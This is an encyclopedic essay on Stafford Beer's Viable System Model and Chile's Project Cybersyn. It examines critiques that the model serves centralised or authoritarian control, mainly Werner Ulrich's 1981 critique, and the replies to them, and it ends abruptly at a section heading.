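# Critiques of Stafford Beer's cybernetics: Werner Ulrich, Michael Jackson and the charge of authoritarianism

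## The Viable System Model and Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer (1926–2002) was a British management consultant and writer who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to the running of organisations. His best-known work is the Viable System Model (VSM), a general account of the five functions that any system needs to exist independently. Between 1971 and 1973 he used it to design Project Cybersyn, a system the Chilean government intended to use to monitor and steer its nationalised industry. Critics soon called the project authoritarian, and in 1981 the philosopher Werner Ulrich used it as the test case for a wider critique of Beer's thinking. Both the model and the project matter to these disputes, and the project the Chilean team built differed in several respects from Beer's design.

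Beer studied philosophy and psychology for a year before he joined the army. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) traced the idea for the model to 1947–48, when he was an army psychologist in charge of 180 illiterate young soldiers. Visitors found the unit extraordinary as a whole, and he began to suspect that the same regularities might govern individuals, groups and entire societies. He was still considering this question when he moved into the steel industry. According to Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), Beer eventually led more than seventy scientists at United Steel, founded a consultancy in operational research (the use of quantitative models to plan operations), and worked for himself from 1970.

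### Variety and Ashby's law

Beer measured complexity by variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can be in. He took this measure from the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, and built the model on Ashby's law of requisite variety. The law holds that only variety in a regulator's responses can reduce the variety of outcomes.

A dyer in a textile mill might find the vat in any of four conditions on a given morning. With one recipe, the four conditions produce four shades of cloth: a, b, c and d. With a second recipe, the same conditions produce b, a, d and c. If the dyer uses the first recipe in the first and third conditions and the second recipe in the other two, only shades a and c result, so two responses halve the variety of the outcomes. To get shade a every morning, the dyer needs four recipes. In general, if a regulator has R responses to D disturbances,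 and no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, at least D/R outcomes remain.

A manager has far fewer responses than there are things that can happen in a factory. Beer concluded from Ashby's law of requisite variety that the manager must attenuate the variety coming in, for instance by filtering reports, amplify the variety going out, or do both. He thought the law as central to management as Newton's laws are to physics. He asked readers who found it a truism why managers constantly act as if it were false. Monetary controls, in his view, lacked the variety to regulate an economy. The law also gives a reason for delegation that doesn't depend on kindness, since no ministry can match the variety of hundreds of factories and the factories have to absorb most of it themselves.

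### The five systems

System One consists of the operations, the units that produce what the whole system produces. In a textile company, these are the mills. Each has its own management, deals directly with its own surroundings, and is itself a viable system.

System Two coordinates the operations. If yarn runs short, two mills may each start hoarding it, leaving the other without enough, and System Two damps such swings. System Three controls the current business of the whole. It has a view of all the mills together, which no single mill has, so it can settle conflicts and share out resources among them.

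System Four plans, using models of the future and looking outside the organisation to markets, technology and economic policy. It bargains with System Three in a process Pickering describes as reciprocal vetoing. System Four proposes a change of plan, and System Three checks whether the existing units could handle it and may send back an alternative. The exchange continues until both accept a plan.

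System Five makes policy and gives the whole system its identity. Beer admitted that deciding who belongs in it is very hard. Shareholders, employees, customers and tax officials will all give different answers to the question "What business are we in?", and an observer who names a system's purpose is probably attributing a purpose of his own to it. Beer's favourite illustration came from Chile in November 1971, when he drew the diagram for President Salvador Allende. Beer had Allende in mind for System Five, but Allende said that it was the people.

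Systems Two to Five form the metasystem, which holds the operations together, though Beer sometimes used the word only for Three, Four and Five. According to Beer, when System Four is missing, the people in Five, who have usually been promoted from Three, return to the daily troubles they understand, and the organisation can then react but not plan. The metasystem also limits the mills' autonomy, a technical term in the VSM that Beer insisted "does not mean zero interference". A unit inevitably gives up some of its variety by belonging to a larger whole.

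### Recursion

Beer's principle of recursion states that "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". A textile mill has its spinning and weaving shops as System One, with a metasystem above them for coordination, control, planning and policy. The textile industry has the mills as its System One, with another metasystem above them. The national industrial economy has textiles, steel and forestry as its System One. At the level of the industry, the mill's director is the manager of one operating unit. Beer extended the series down to cells and up to the planet, and he accepted that any system belongs to many series at once, as a worker belongs to a firm, a family and a church.

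In Chile, one design could therefore in principle serve every level from the shop floor to the presidential palace. Eden Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), the Spanish translation of a 2006 article, reproduces the team's mapping for a state enterprise and for CORFO, the state development corporation that ran the nationalised sector. The table shows this mapping alongside the parts of the nervous system that Pickering lists from Beer's books.

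| System | Nervous system | State enterprise | CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: operations | Organs and limbs under reflex control | Individual plants | Sector committees, e.g. textiles |
| Two: coordination | Sympathetic system | Information unit | Telex network and data processing |
| Three: control | Pons and medulla | Operations management | General management |
| Four: planning | Diencephalon and ganglia | Development management | Planning vice-president, operations room, simulator |
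| Five: policy and identity | Cortex | Board and government-appointed manager | Executive vice-president |

The enterprise column was aspirational. Most Chilean state enterprises had no System Four, and Medina reports that the plans for such hierarchies within plants, enterprises and sector committees never materialised.

### A scientific model or an analogy

Beer denied that he was comparing firms to bodies, although his neurological vocabulary led many readers to think so. His early version of the model used set theory, which readers found too difficult, so he used the language of neurophysiology in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he derived the model again from first principles.

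As Beer described it, the method starts with a loose analogy, say between a brain and a firm, and replaces each side with a rigorous description. Each description is a homomorphism, meaning that it merges many elements of the real system into one but preserves the relations among them. If the two descriptions then correspond element by element, the structure they share is a scientific model of a whole class of systems, just as gravitation covers both Newton's apple and the objects Galileo supposedly dropped at Pisa. Beer held that the five functions were necessary and sufficient for viability in any organism or organisation. He granted that no one can prove a model and that the number five depended on how he had divided things up, but he reported that the pattern had held each time he and others tried it on a new case.

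People might seem not to fit the pattern because, unlike livers, they have free will. Beer replied that the model concerns how an element functions under the constraints of its job, not who holds that job. Members who find a system oppressive can leave, and the system will continue unless they had some property it cannot replace.

### Project Cybersyn

Allende won the presidency in 1970 and set out to make Chile socialist by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other large companies, faster than it could find people to run them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post in CORFO, wrote to Beer on 13 July 1971 to ask for advice. Beer arrived in Santiago on 4 November and met Allende eight days later. Allende approved the plan but wanted a system that would decentralise, involve the workers and cut bureaucracy.

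Cybernet was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over long distances. Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her 2011 book, notes that the state telecommunications company had 400 of these machines in storage, unused since the 1960s. Beer would have liked every factory to process its figures on its own computer. Chile could not afford that, so the factories sent their figures to one mainframe in Santiago. Beer spoke of control in "real time", but each enterprise transmitted once a day.

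*Cyberstride* was the software on that mainframe. Engineers visited the plants, talked to workers and managers, drew a flow chart of production and picked the quantities that mattered, such as output or raw materials used. One index tracked absenteeism as a sign of social unease. The programs used Bayesian forecasting, which revises estimates as each new figure arrives, to judge whether an unusual value was a passing anomaly, a sudden shift to a new level or the start of a trend.

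*CHECO* (from "Chilean economy") was a simulator that let the government try out policies before adopting them. Ron Anderton's team in England did most of the work, and a Chilean group checked it closely. Early tests against national statistics gave disappointing results, which Beer's team blamed on the statistics being late.

The operations room had seven chairs in a circle, facing inward, with screens around them. It had large buttons instead of keyboards, partly because Beer hoped that workers' committees would one day use the room. The room looked futuristic, but much of the display depended on hand-posted notices and slides that staff prepared before each meeting.

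In the 1981 edition of *Brain of the Firm*, quoted by Pickering, Beer wrote that "some ten or a dozen indices" were enough to monitor each plant, and that by November 1972 the system took in about 400 enterprises and roughly 70 per cent of the "socio-industrial economy". Medina gives smaller numbers. The engineers chose about five variables per plant, and the team planned to have thirty enterprises on line by August 1972. That number would rise to 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, or more than a hundred, by May 1973. The gap may be partly because Beer counted every enterprise that the telex network reached, while Medina counted only those whose figures the software handled. If a little over a hundred industries made up 26.7 per cent, the nationalised sector had at least 375, close to Beer's 400. On either count, many more enterprises had a telex link to Santiago than had full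 cybernetic monitoring.

### How an algedonic signal travels

An algedonic signal (from the Greek for pain and pleasure) is an alarm that passes to a higher level when a lower one has not corrected a problem in the agreed time. In Cybersyn, a signal about a textile mill, for example, was to travel as follows.

1. The mill sends its daily figures to Santiago, where Cyberstride compares each index with a range that the engineers have set beforehand.
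2. If the index lies within the range and shows no worrying trend, the program discards it. Nobody higher up sees it.
3. If it falls outside, an alert goes back to the enterprise's *interventor*, the manager whom the government has appointed, and to no one else. The interventor now has a fixed recovery time in which to deal with the trouble in any way he likes.
4. If the time runs out and the index is still abnormal, the alert goes to the textile committee in CORFO.
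5. If the committee cannot solve the problem, CORFO's general management (System Three) hears of it.
6. A hard or urgent case brings general management and CORFO's most senior officials together in the operations room (System Four), where they can reallocate resources or change the plan.
7. If that fails too, the top of CORFO (System Five) decides how to intervene in production.

Under this design, an enterprise keeps its freedom as long as it copes, but it cannot stop the alarm once its recovery time runs out. The length of the recovery time therefore determines how much freedom the enterprise has. The engineers set that length for each plant, a task Beer called "designing freedom". He believed that a well-chosen recovery time would give each enterprise as much autonomy as the stability of the whole system allowed.

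In practice, the system was simpler and more centralised than Beer's design. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the enterprises' data each afternoon, processed them and sent the results by telex to the control room at CORFO. The office did not alert the individual interventors or follow Beer's algedonic procedure.

### What was working in September 1973

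The telex network was the only component that the government used regularly. It proved useful in October 1972, when a strike by truck owners threatened to halt the economy. By Beer's estimate it carried 2,000 messages a day, which helped officials direct fuel, materials and the roughly 200 trucks whose operators were still loyal to the government. Afterwards CORFO used it to compile a daily report on production and transport for the president. Its data were a few days old, whereas earlier statistics had taken six months to arrive.

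Cyberstride produced its first printout on 21 March 1972 with a temporary program written in London, and the permanent version began running that November. CHECO never left the experimental stage; Pickering quotes Beer's admission that his plan to feed it fresh factory data every day "remains a dream unfulfilled". Beer described the operations room as being in "experimental working order" by 10 January 1973, while Medina writes that the team finished a prototype of very limited function at the end of December 1972 and that the room never went into operation. On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces bombed the palace and overthrew the government, and the project ended.

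## The charge that Beer's model serves those in power, 1973–1980

The Chilean team built the first parts of Cybersyn without publicity and planned to announce the project early in 1973. British underground papers reported the story in January, followed by the national papers, and the coverage was hostile. Beer gave his own account on 14 February, in a lecture at Brighton Polytechnic called "Fanfare for Effective Freedom". The quarrel that followed lasted for the rest of the decade. Some of it was name-calling, but the critics also argued that a better instrument of control benefits whoever holds it.

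### The lecture and the first attacks

Beer's Chilean colleagues read a draft of his lecture before he gave it and had doubts. As Medina recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), Raúl Espejo, a senior member of the team, telexed that instability might be indispensable to historical development. He added that society posed a problem of power as well as control, and that people might use cybernetics for social repression if it ignored power. Beer replied that he could not write his next book in one lecture.

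In the lecture Beer argued that science could compute forms of organisation to suit people both as individuals with a right to choose and as members of a society with a collective right to choose. He called the opposition between centralisation and decentralisation a myth, since no living body could survive at either extreme. He granted that an alarm that reaches higher management threatens a factory's freedom, but argued that society runs a greater risk if the failure of one of its parts goes unreported. He used "effective freedom" to mean the freedom that remains once the whole is stable.

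Joseph Hanlon attacked the lecture in *New Scientist* the next day. He wrote that Beer believed in managing people from the top down and thought real community control too permissive. He called the result "a tool that vastly increases the power at the top" and said many people would think Beer "the supertechnocrat of them all". Hanlon was unfair about Beer's beliefs, since two months earlier Beer had proposed in a report for the Chilean team that workers control both the design and the use of the technology. Hanlon's claim about the tool is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on what Beer wanted.

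Beer wrote to the magazine to protest at a "hysterical verbal onslaught" that he felt implied he was a liar. Herbert Grosch of the US National Bureau of Standards then called him a liar outright. Grosch argued that nobody could have built such a system so quickly with Chile's "strange and primitive" hardware and software, and that humanity should be glad nobody could, because the whole concept was "beastly". Beer replied that the project had done what he said it had, and suggested that people in Washington might find it intolerable that a Marxist country had done it first "on a shoestring".

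Each man was partly right on the facts. The telex network and the forecasting software were running by then, but the simulator and the operations room were unfinished, so Beer's answer overstated what was working if he meant the whole design. Grosch's doubts about feasibility don't support Hanlon's case, because a system that doesn't work can't increase anyone's power.

Other governments apparently thought it could work. On 1 March Beer telexed Espejo that accusations were coming from Britain and the United States, and invitations to build comparable systems from Brazil and South Africa. "You can see what a false position I am in," he wrote. Brazil was then under military rule and South Africa under apartheid. The invitations suggest that authoritarian governments saw nothing in the VSM to put them off, though they don't show that the model is authoritarian.

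### Whose objectives?

John Adams made a more careful case in a review in *Science for People*, the magazine of the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science. Rod Thomas (2006) quotes the review at length while defending Beer in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* Adams called the model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny" because of its generality. Beer had presented it as an account of any viable system, so it must work for a slave and his master, or a dog and his trainer, just as it works for a worker and a minister. A theory that covers all these relationships equally well gives no grounds for preferring one to another.

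Adams also compared Beer with the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that anyone who designs a culture is controlling human behaviour and should admit it. Beer would have rejected the comparison, because he defined control as a system's regulation of itself and dismissed the ordinary notion of control as "a crude process of coercion". Yet in a 1969 speech to UNESCO he had advised managers to leave a system's internal behaviour alone and change its structure, so that its natural behaviour becomes different. This is gentler than giving orders, but the manager still decides which behaviour is wanted, so the comparison holds on this point.

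The review is strongest on Chile. Adams argued that the crisis there was about who should be in control, and that Beer was offering one of the contenders a tool to strengthen its hold. Such a tool would be a problem only if people disagreed about objectives, which Beer and Allende seemed to think unlikely. Adams compared their confusion of government with society to Louis XIV's supposed remark that he was the state. Chileans certainly did disagree about objectives. Four months before the lecture, truck owners had tried to halt the economy.

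Beer almost certainly replied. Maria Grogan's *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994* (2022) lists Beer's "Cybernetic Consciousness (a repudiation)" in the June–July 1973 issue of *Science for People*, the next issue after the one with Adams's review. The title and timing suggest that it answered Adams, but they don't show which of his arguments Beer addressed.

In 1977 Patrick Rivett asked, "Who controls the controller?" Under Beer's principle of recursion, each level is in theory controlled by the one above it. The textile committee watches over the mill, CORFO watches over the committee, and so on up to the planet. In practice the series stopped at the Chilean state, which had no working metasystem above it, so control would have had to come from below. Allende had said that the people were System Five, but Cybersyn gave them no way to act in that role. Beer designed a meter with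 which television viewers could show politicians their pleasure or displeasure, but the government never introduced it. Chile's elections and congress did restrain Allende, but the constitution provided those checks independently of Beer's model.

Beer anticipated the charge in a 1970 lecture, "The Liberty Machine", where he complained that it was easy to condemn the idea of a metasystem as totalitarian. He described a government in which "competent information is free to act" without waiting for bureaucratic procedure. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* identifies two gaps in this proposal. Beer did not examine what makes information competent or how to settle disputes between experts. He also did not explain how to distinguish bureaucracy from the checks and balances that slow a government down to prevent abuse. The second gap matters more for Rivett's question, because those checks are the usual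 answer to it.

Peter Checkland, a British systems thinker, returned to the subject in 1980 when he reviewed *The Heart of Enterprise* for the journal *Futures*. He complained that Beer assumed his position instead of arguing for it. He thought that the book, if taken too seriously, offered "a negative utopia". Beer would dearly like to call the operating units autonomous, but they have only as much freedom as the cohesion of the system permits. Checkland thought readers should be scared that Beer defined the system "monolithically", as one thing with one identity. If a textile industry is at once a source of cloth, a source of jobs and a place where workers learn to run factories, there are several answers to what its cohesion requires.

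### Freedom as a calculation

Checkland had described Beer's rule accurately, but Beer saw it as a protection. In *The Heart of Enterprise* he wrote that the metasystem must intervene, but only as far as needed to hold the system together. The rule limits the people at the top as much as the people below. A ministry breaks the rule if it meddles in a mill's shift patterns when nothing else depends on them.

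Beer said that the right amount of freedom could be calculated. In the 1973 lecture he described liberty as "a computable function of effectiveness", wherever a system's "objectives are known". If people treat freedom and oppression purely as values, he argued, self-interest will decide the outcome and they will fight to the death for arrangements that could not survive anyway. By 1979 he was calling freedom a computable function of "systemic purpose as perceived", and he admitted that this sounded heartless.

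Suppose the workers in a mill want to stop the looms for four hours of a forty-hour week to hold assemblies, and output falls by a tenth. If the government's purpose is to relieve a shortage of cloth, the engineers might calculate that the alarm should sound when output drops below 95 per cent of normal. The assemblies then trigger it, and if they continue past the recovery time, the textile committee may step in. If the purpose is also to teach workers to manage, the engineers might set the limit at 85 per cent, and no alert leaves the mill. Both calculations are sound, but the workers are freer in the second case because someone chose a different purpose, and no calculation made that choice.

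Adams, Rivett and Checkland all criticized this gap in different ways. The change in Beer's wording makes it easier to see, because "objectives are known" suggests a settled fact, whereas "purpose as perceived" raises the question of who perceives it. In Beer's general view, an observer attributes a purpose to a system. If so, a minister and a weaver who see different purposes in the same mill will calculate different amounts of freedom for it, and Beer's formula gives no way to choose between them. His rule of least intervention has the same weakness, because in a dispute the metasystem will usually judge what cohesion requires.

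### Can people leave?

In a 1984 paper, Beer answered the free-will objection with an argument that depends on the claim that people who find their role oppressive can leave it.

This reply has some force for an employee. A weaver who dislikes the mill can look for work in a bakery, and a firm that drives out too many weavers will suffer for it. The reply is weaker where the state owns the industry, since a weaver who moves to another nationalised mill has changed units without leaving the larger system. It is weakest for a citizen. Leaving a state means finding another that will accept you, and usually giving up a home, a language and a livelihood. A government can also refuse to let people go.

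After the coup in Chile, Beer spent the autumn of 1973 trying to get his Chilean colleagues out of the country. In November he wrote to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster that the effort was going well for ten families. Flores was in a concentration camp, and Beer feared he might be shot. The new regime held him for three years, until Amnesty International helped to negotiate his release. On Beer's account, a system survives the loss of any members it can replace, so a state could lose a great many unhappy citizens and remain viable, and their leaving would put little pressure on it to change.

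### Mutual adjustment and central direction

In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Andrew Pickering argues that the critics mistook the model for a chain of command and never mentioned that its levels adjust to each other, which is what makes it cybernetic. On his reading, a veto from one level also invites the other to propose something new. Pickering connects this to a political principle of Beer's. Other people are too complex for anyone to know or control fully, so each party should restrict the other's variety as little as it can.

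This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the VSM is a computerised organisation chart, but it does less for the workers than it first appears. Pickering's worked example of reciprocal vetoing is between System Three and System Four, which both belong to the metasystem. A mill has no comparable veto in the alarm procedure, since it cannot stop an alarm once its recovery time has run out. Pickering himself finds Beer hard to defend here. Beer assumed that higher management would respond to a cry for help by helping, but a management bent on profit might close the plant instead. Pickering also accepts that Beer seems to have expected new plans and goals to come mainly from above.

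In Chile, it is doubtful that factories even got the period of grace that Beer's design allowed them before the centre heard of a problem. Benadof remembered his office reporting to CORFO without alerting the factory managers. Telexes in the project's archive, cited by Medina, show staff alerting the enterprise, the CORFO telex room and Espejo at the same time. The two accounts disagree about whether the factories were alerted, but in both the centre heard immediately. But Espejo and Benadof had no authority to make factories take part, and many managers were unconvinced that they should, so the system would have been a weak means of controlling them.

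The October 1972 strike is the best evidence of how the government used the network under pressure. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace for Allende, the cabinet, the heads of the governing parties and the national labour federation, about 35 people by one participant's estimate. Specialised centres handled areas such as transport, energy, banking and health. Telex machines and a secret telephone network of 84 numbers carried information up to these centres and orders back down, bypassing the bureaucracy. The Cybersyn telex room in CORFO became the command centre for industry.

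Pickering concedes that the network worked in these weeks as an instrument of surveillance and command, with no give-and-take between levels. Details in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* qualify this slightly. Factory managers used the telex to ask for fuel or a truck, and the sector committees passed the requests on to enterprises that could help. Much of the resistance to the strike was also independent of the palace. Workers defended their factories, adapted machines to new tasks and set up their own networks to distribute goods. Any government facing such a strike would probably have centralised, so the episode is weak evidence of what Beer's model prescribes. It does show that officials could turn the equipment to central direction within weeks, and that nothing in the design prevented this.

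Beer himself supplied the most awkward evidence. In the second edition of *Brain of the Firm*, he recalled receiving "several strange messages" from Allende's political opponents at the end of July 1973. They thought Cybersyn was the best project of Allende's government and expected his successor to continue it, without any "nonsense" about worker participation. Beer found the messages obnoxious. The story rests on his word alone, but he had no obvious reason to invent something so useful to his critics. If it is true, some of Allende's opponents believed they could keep the system without worker participation, which is what Hanlon had warned of in February. The officers who seized power that September did not continue the project.

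### Readers who found no need for hierarchy

Some of the model's most committed later users have strongly opposed having bosses. Jon Walker, who had worked at the British wholefood cooperative Suma, wrote a guide to the VSM for cooperatives and federations. He treated the metasystem as a service to the operating units. Somebody has to coordinate, plan and settle policy, but the members can do these jobs themselves, and a general meeting can act as System Five. Thomas Swann, in *Anarchist Cybernetics* (2020), distinguished a hierarchy of functions from a hierarchy of people. Deciding on strategy is a different level of task from carrying it out, but the same people can do both, as when an assembly sets a direction and its working groups act on it.

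Beer's insistence that the five systems are functions supports this reading and refutes the claim that the VSM requires a ruling group, but it doesn't answer Adams. People usually join a cooperative by choice, with some idea of what it is for, and those who lose an argument can leave without severe hardship. Chileans in 1973, however, disagreed about what the economy was for, and most of them had nowhere else to go.

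## Werner Ulrich's critique of 1981 and the replies to it

In reviews and short articles, Adams, Rivett and Checkland had asked who sets an organisation's objectives. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss philosopher of planning, built a long article around the question in the *Journal of Applied Systems Analysis* in 1981, taking Cybersyn as his case. Its title, "A critique of pure cybernetic reason", follows Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. Ulrich argued that Beer's theory gave people no help in deciding what an organisation should be for. He did not object to Beer's motives. John Beckford (1993), a consultant who defended the VSM in his doctoral thesis, *The Viable System Model: A More Adequate Tool for Practising Management?*, reports that Ulrich regretted that the project had stopped so soon and thought Beer was committed to ethical and democratic ends.

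### Control from within, ends from outside

Ulrich started from Kant's distinction between theoretical and practical reason. In the passages Thomas quotes, theoretical reason "produces explanation of what is", while practical reason guides action and the "design of what ought to be". An engineer uses theoretical reason to work out how far a mill's output can fall before the clothing factories run short. Deciding whether the mill should make cheap cloth for the poor or fine cloth for export requires practical reason, because measuring the looms cannot settle that question.

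Anyone who designs institutions has to decide such things, so Ulrich wanted a systems theory that supported practical reason. His chief test was whether a theory dealt with intrinsic motivation as well as intrinsic control. By intrinsic control he meant a system's ability to keep itself stable through internal and external changes without an outside controller. By intrinsic motivation he meant "internal autonomy and responsibility for choice".

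He also distinguished purposive systems, which serve ends set from outside, from purposeful systems, which can deliberate on their own ends and choose them. A heating system with a thermostat is purposive because it holds a room at 19 degrees, a temperature the family chose. The family is purposeful because its members can discuss whether they would rather be warm or save money, and then change the setting.

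Beer himself used the phrase "intrinsic control" in a paper on the VSM first published in 1984. He applied it to cases where the event that disturbs a system also sets off the response. For instance, a yarn shortage that slows a mill's looms also prompts the mill's buyer to order more. Following Ashby, Beer classed outcomes as good or bad according to whether the system stays viable. Ulrich accepted that a viable system steers itself in this way. He described the ideal of viability as "one of intrinsic control, but extrinsic motivation", because somebody else has chosen the system's direction.

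A defender can cite Beckford, who argues that long-term survival is a system's overriding goal and that its other goals are means to survival, which can change with circumstances. This gives the VSM an end, but one that leaves important choices open. A mill might survive as a state enterprise, a cooperative or a private firm making army uniforms, and the people in it will care a great deal which of these it becomes. Beer assigned that choice to System Five but gave no method for making it.

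Ulrich also drew a harsher conclusion, classing the VSM as "scientistic" thinking, which disavows "the very possibility of practical reason". That goes too far, because Beer never denied that people can reason about ends. But he did claim that freedom was computable once the purpose was known, and a reader could easily mistake the calculation for his whole argument.

According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, Ulrich also inferred that since the VSM contains no goals of its own, the goals must come from the top. This doesn't follow from the model alone, because a general meeting could also choose the goals, as in Walker's cooperatives. Ulrich needed evidence from Chile to show that the goals there came from the top.

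### Ulrich's reading of Cybersyn

Ulrich argued that Cybersyn's built-in purpose was "a one-sided efficiency of production". In his view, it only helped workers become better tools of industry, and the government had missed a chance to democratise the workplace. He granted that higher productivity was meant to serve democratic socialism, but he judged the tool itself closer to "managerial fascism".

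The phrase is excessive for a government that answered to elections and a hostile congress, but the objections behind it are more specific. Cyberstride could show where a symptom had appeared but not what had caused it, so officials still needed ordinary reports and analysis to solve the problem. The system's values lay in its inputs, because whoever decided what to measure also decided what counted as trouble. Ulrich expected people to fight over that power and to enter figures that would produce the reports they wanted. He predicted "increasing centralisation, corruption and sabotage". Nobody could test the prediction, because the system barely ran before the coup.

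Ulrich also objected that the experts and the government had decided between them what progress and democratisation meant. In his view, the design replaced "dialogue between purposeful and responsible humans" with the computer's output. Beckford points out that the operations room was a place for people to sit and talk. He concedes that these people would have been the decision makers, which leaves most of Ulrich's objection unanswered.

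### An alarm that the manager cannot hold back

An invented case shows how much depends on the inputs. A mill's output normally lies between 90 and 105 per cent of its target, and the mill has five working days to correct a fall. The manager takes some weavers off the looms for ten working days to train them on new machines, and output drops to 80 per cent. On the sixth day an alert goes to the textile committee.

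In Cybersyn, engineers chose the index. If they had counted trained weavers instead of cloth, the same ten days would have registered as an improvement. Engineers also set the recovery time, and with a limit of fifteen days no alert would have left the mill. The committee learns from the alert only that output has been low for too long. It might send help or wait, but it might also order the weavers back to their looms or ask for a new manager. Under Beer's rule of least intervention, it may do no more than the cohesion of the industry requires, but the committee would decide how much that was.

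The manager knows that the fall is harmless but cannot stop the alert. Ulrich thought this was a mistake. In Pickering's account of the argument, managers in a less automatic system learn which signals matter and pass on only those, which gives the people below them some protection against a vindictive superior. Beckford draws two further problems from Ulrich's analysis. Badly chosen indices could flood senior officials with alarms, and managers would lose the freedom to depart from the norm for a good local reason. In theory, the president could end up making decisions about a single factory.

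The automatic alarm is defensible because a manager who can shield his workers can also hide his own failures. If output is low because he has let the machines decay, the weavers and the clothing factories are better off with a signal he can't suppress. A less rigid design might send the alarm on time with the manager's explanation attached, so the committee would learn about the training. Ulrich's objection applies more to an alarm with no explanation than to automatic warnings in general.

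The same signals could be used for surveillance. Cybersyn's absenteeism index might rise because of influenza, bad buses or a quarrel with the manager, and the figure would not show which. A sympathetic ministry might ask the workers what was wrong, but a hostile one would have a list of factories where it might expect resistance. Ulrich warned that "tools which can be abused sooner or later will be abused", under socialist and capitalist governments alike. The officers who took power in 1973 abandoned the project, so Cybersyn never confirmed his warning, but nothing in its design would have stopped them from using the figures.

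### How far workers took part

Ulrich's charge of a missed opportunity depends largely on what happened when the engineers modelled the plants. Beer's procedure, which Beckford quotes from the second edition of *Brain of the Firm*, was for the team to explain the flow chart to the people in a plant, enlist their help in drawing it, and then get their agreement on the measures of performance. Beer admitted that "this was not always being done in the intended spirit". The team members were chosen for professional merit, regardless of their politics, and Beer thought that a typical Chilean professional would treat a worker with some condescension unless he had strong left-wing convictions. Beer believed this was probably why some reporters called the project technocratic.

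In notes on Medina's history, one reader more bluntly describes the choice of variables as "not something workers had much to do with" and dismisses Beer's statements to the contrary as "just talk". This is unfair to Beer's intentions. He planned for the factories' worker committees to add their own measures later, and the team was preparing a manual, to be released with the operations room, that would explain the whole project in everyday language.

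Beckford answers Ulrich by writing that the committees "were involved" in selecting the criteria for their plants. Earlier in the same thesis, however, he says their role was intended for a further stage of development. The earlier account fits better with Beer's admission. Workers probably gave the engineers information in many plants, but there is little sign that the workers decided what the system would measure.

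Even full participation in the modelling might not have protected the workers. An article in the magazine *Jacobin*, quoted in *Project Cybersin* (2020), criticises Beer for ignoring what could happen once software contained the workers' knowledge, "especially if the political context changed". A weaver who knows why the looms stop on damp mornings has some bargaining power. Once an engineer has put her explanation in the flow chart, the next manager needs her less. Workers would have needed a say in how others used the model as well as in how the engineers built it.

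Ulrich was largely right about participation, though he was judging an unfinished project. The team had less than two years, and for much of that time the government was struggling to keep the economy running.

### "El pueblo"

Beer replied to Ulrich in the same journal in 1983, in a paper Grogan lists as "A Reply to Ulrich's Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason". Pickering wrote in 2010 that he did not know whether Beer had ever answered the point about the manager's lost discretion.

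Allende's remark that System Five was "el pueblo", the people, suggests another reply to Ulrich. He made it when Beer explained the model to him at the presidential palace. If the people really do fill System Five, the system's members set its ends and Ulrich is wrong.

The rest of the design doesn't support this. Beckford, retelling the story, writes that System Five was the people "as represented by" Allende, which puts the president back in the position he had just given up. He also quotes Beer's plan for applying the model at each level of the state, in which System Five is always an official. It is the president for the government, the Minister of Economics for industry as a whole, and an under-secretary with a committee for each industrial sector.

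A defender might say that Allende's government was answerable to the popular will because he had won an election. Pickering considers this reply and observes that it applies to Chile in those years and not to the VSM, which a government could use without holding any elections. The reply also doesn't address the workplace, since voting in 1970 gave a weaver no influence over whether the index for her mill measured cloth or training.

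### Thomas on freedom and poverty

In his 2006 defence, Rod Thomas argues that the critics use the word "freedom" without saying what it means, and he borrows an analysis from the British philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer pictured a person's freedom as a *Spielraum*, a space to play in. We can ask what obstacles the space contains, how large it is, and who or what fixed its boundaries. The answers are independent, so a person may be free by one measure and unfree by another.

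Thomas connects the obstacles with Ashby's law. His example is a conference delegate who wants tea in the morning and coffee at lunch. She gets each drink only if the caterers stock both and she can tell them which she wants. Variety in the supply therefore makes her free to choose, and a cybernetician who designs for enough variety removes obstacles to freedom. Thomas thinks this resolves the apparent paradox of designing freedom. However, the example takes the delegate's wishes and the menu as given, and Ulrich was asking who decides what is on the menu.

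Thomas has a better argument about the size of the space. Allende's coalition estimated in its 1969 programme that half a million Chilean families were homeless, that as many again lived without adequate drainage, drinking water or light, and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. A tenth of the population, together with foreign-owned businesses, consumed half the national income. Thomas cites Bertrand Russell's view that nobody who lacks food or housing is free, and asks how much weight Ulrich gave to whether people could eat.

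The figures come from a party programme, but the point doesn't depend on their being exact. Ulrich's "that is all" makes production sound like a trivial aim, but in a poor country more food and cloth would have improved a great many people's lives. The argument shows that the government had a good reason to want higher output, but not that it had to exclude the workers from deciding how to get it. It also relies on practical reason, since Thomas takes the purpose from a political programme and defends it on moral grounds.

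Thomas recognises that Ulrich, Adams and Rivett were concerned with who fixes the boundaries, and he quotes Ayer's remark that this consideration "turns the scale". Ayer imagined a scientifically planned society whose members had plenty of options and few obstacles. He thought nearly everyone would still call them unfree, because others had settled the pattern of their lives in advance.

Thomas argues that Beer had addressed this, citing a discussion in Beer's *Decision and Control* (1966) of four ways people come to hold beliefs, taken from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. People may cling to what they have been conditioned to think, defer to authority, reason from the assumptions of their language, or use science, which Beer preferred. This is a theory of how managers should form their opinions, and it does not deal with whether weavers get to set the limits they work under. Thomas's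 claim that Beer covered all three aspects of freedom therefore fails for the one Ulrich cared about most.

### Whether the model is value-free

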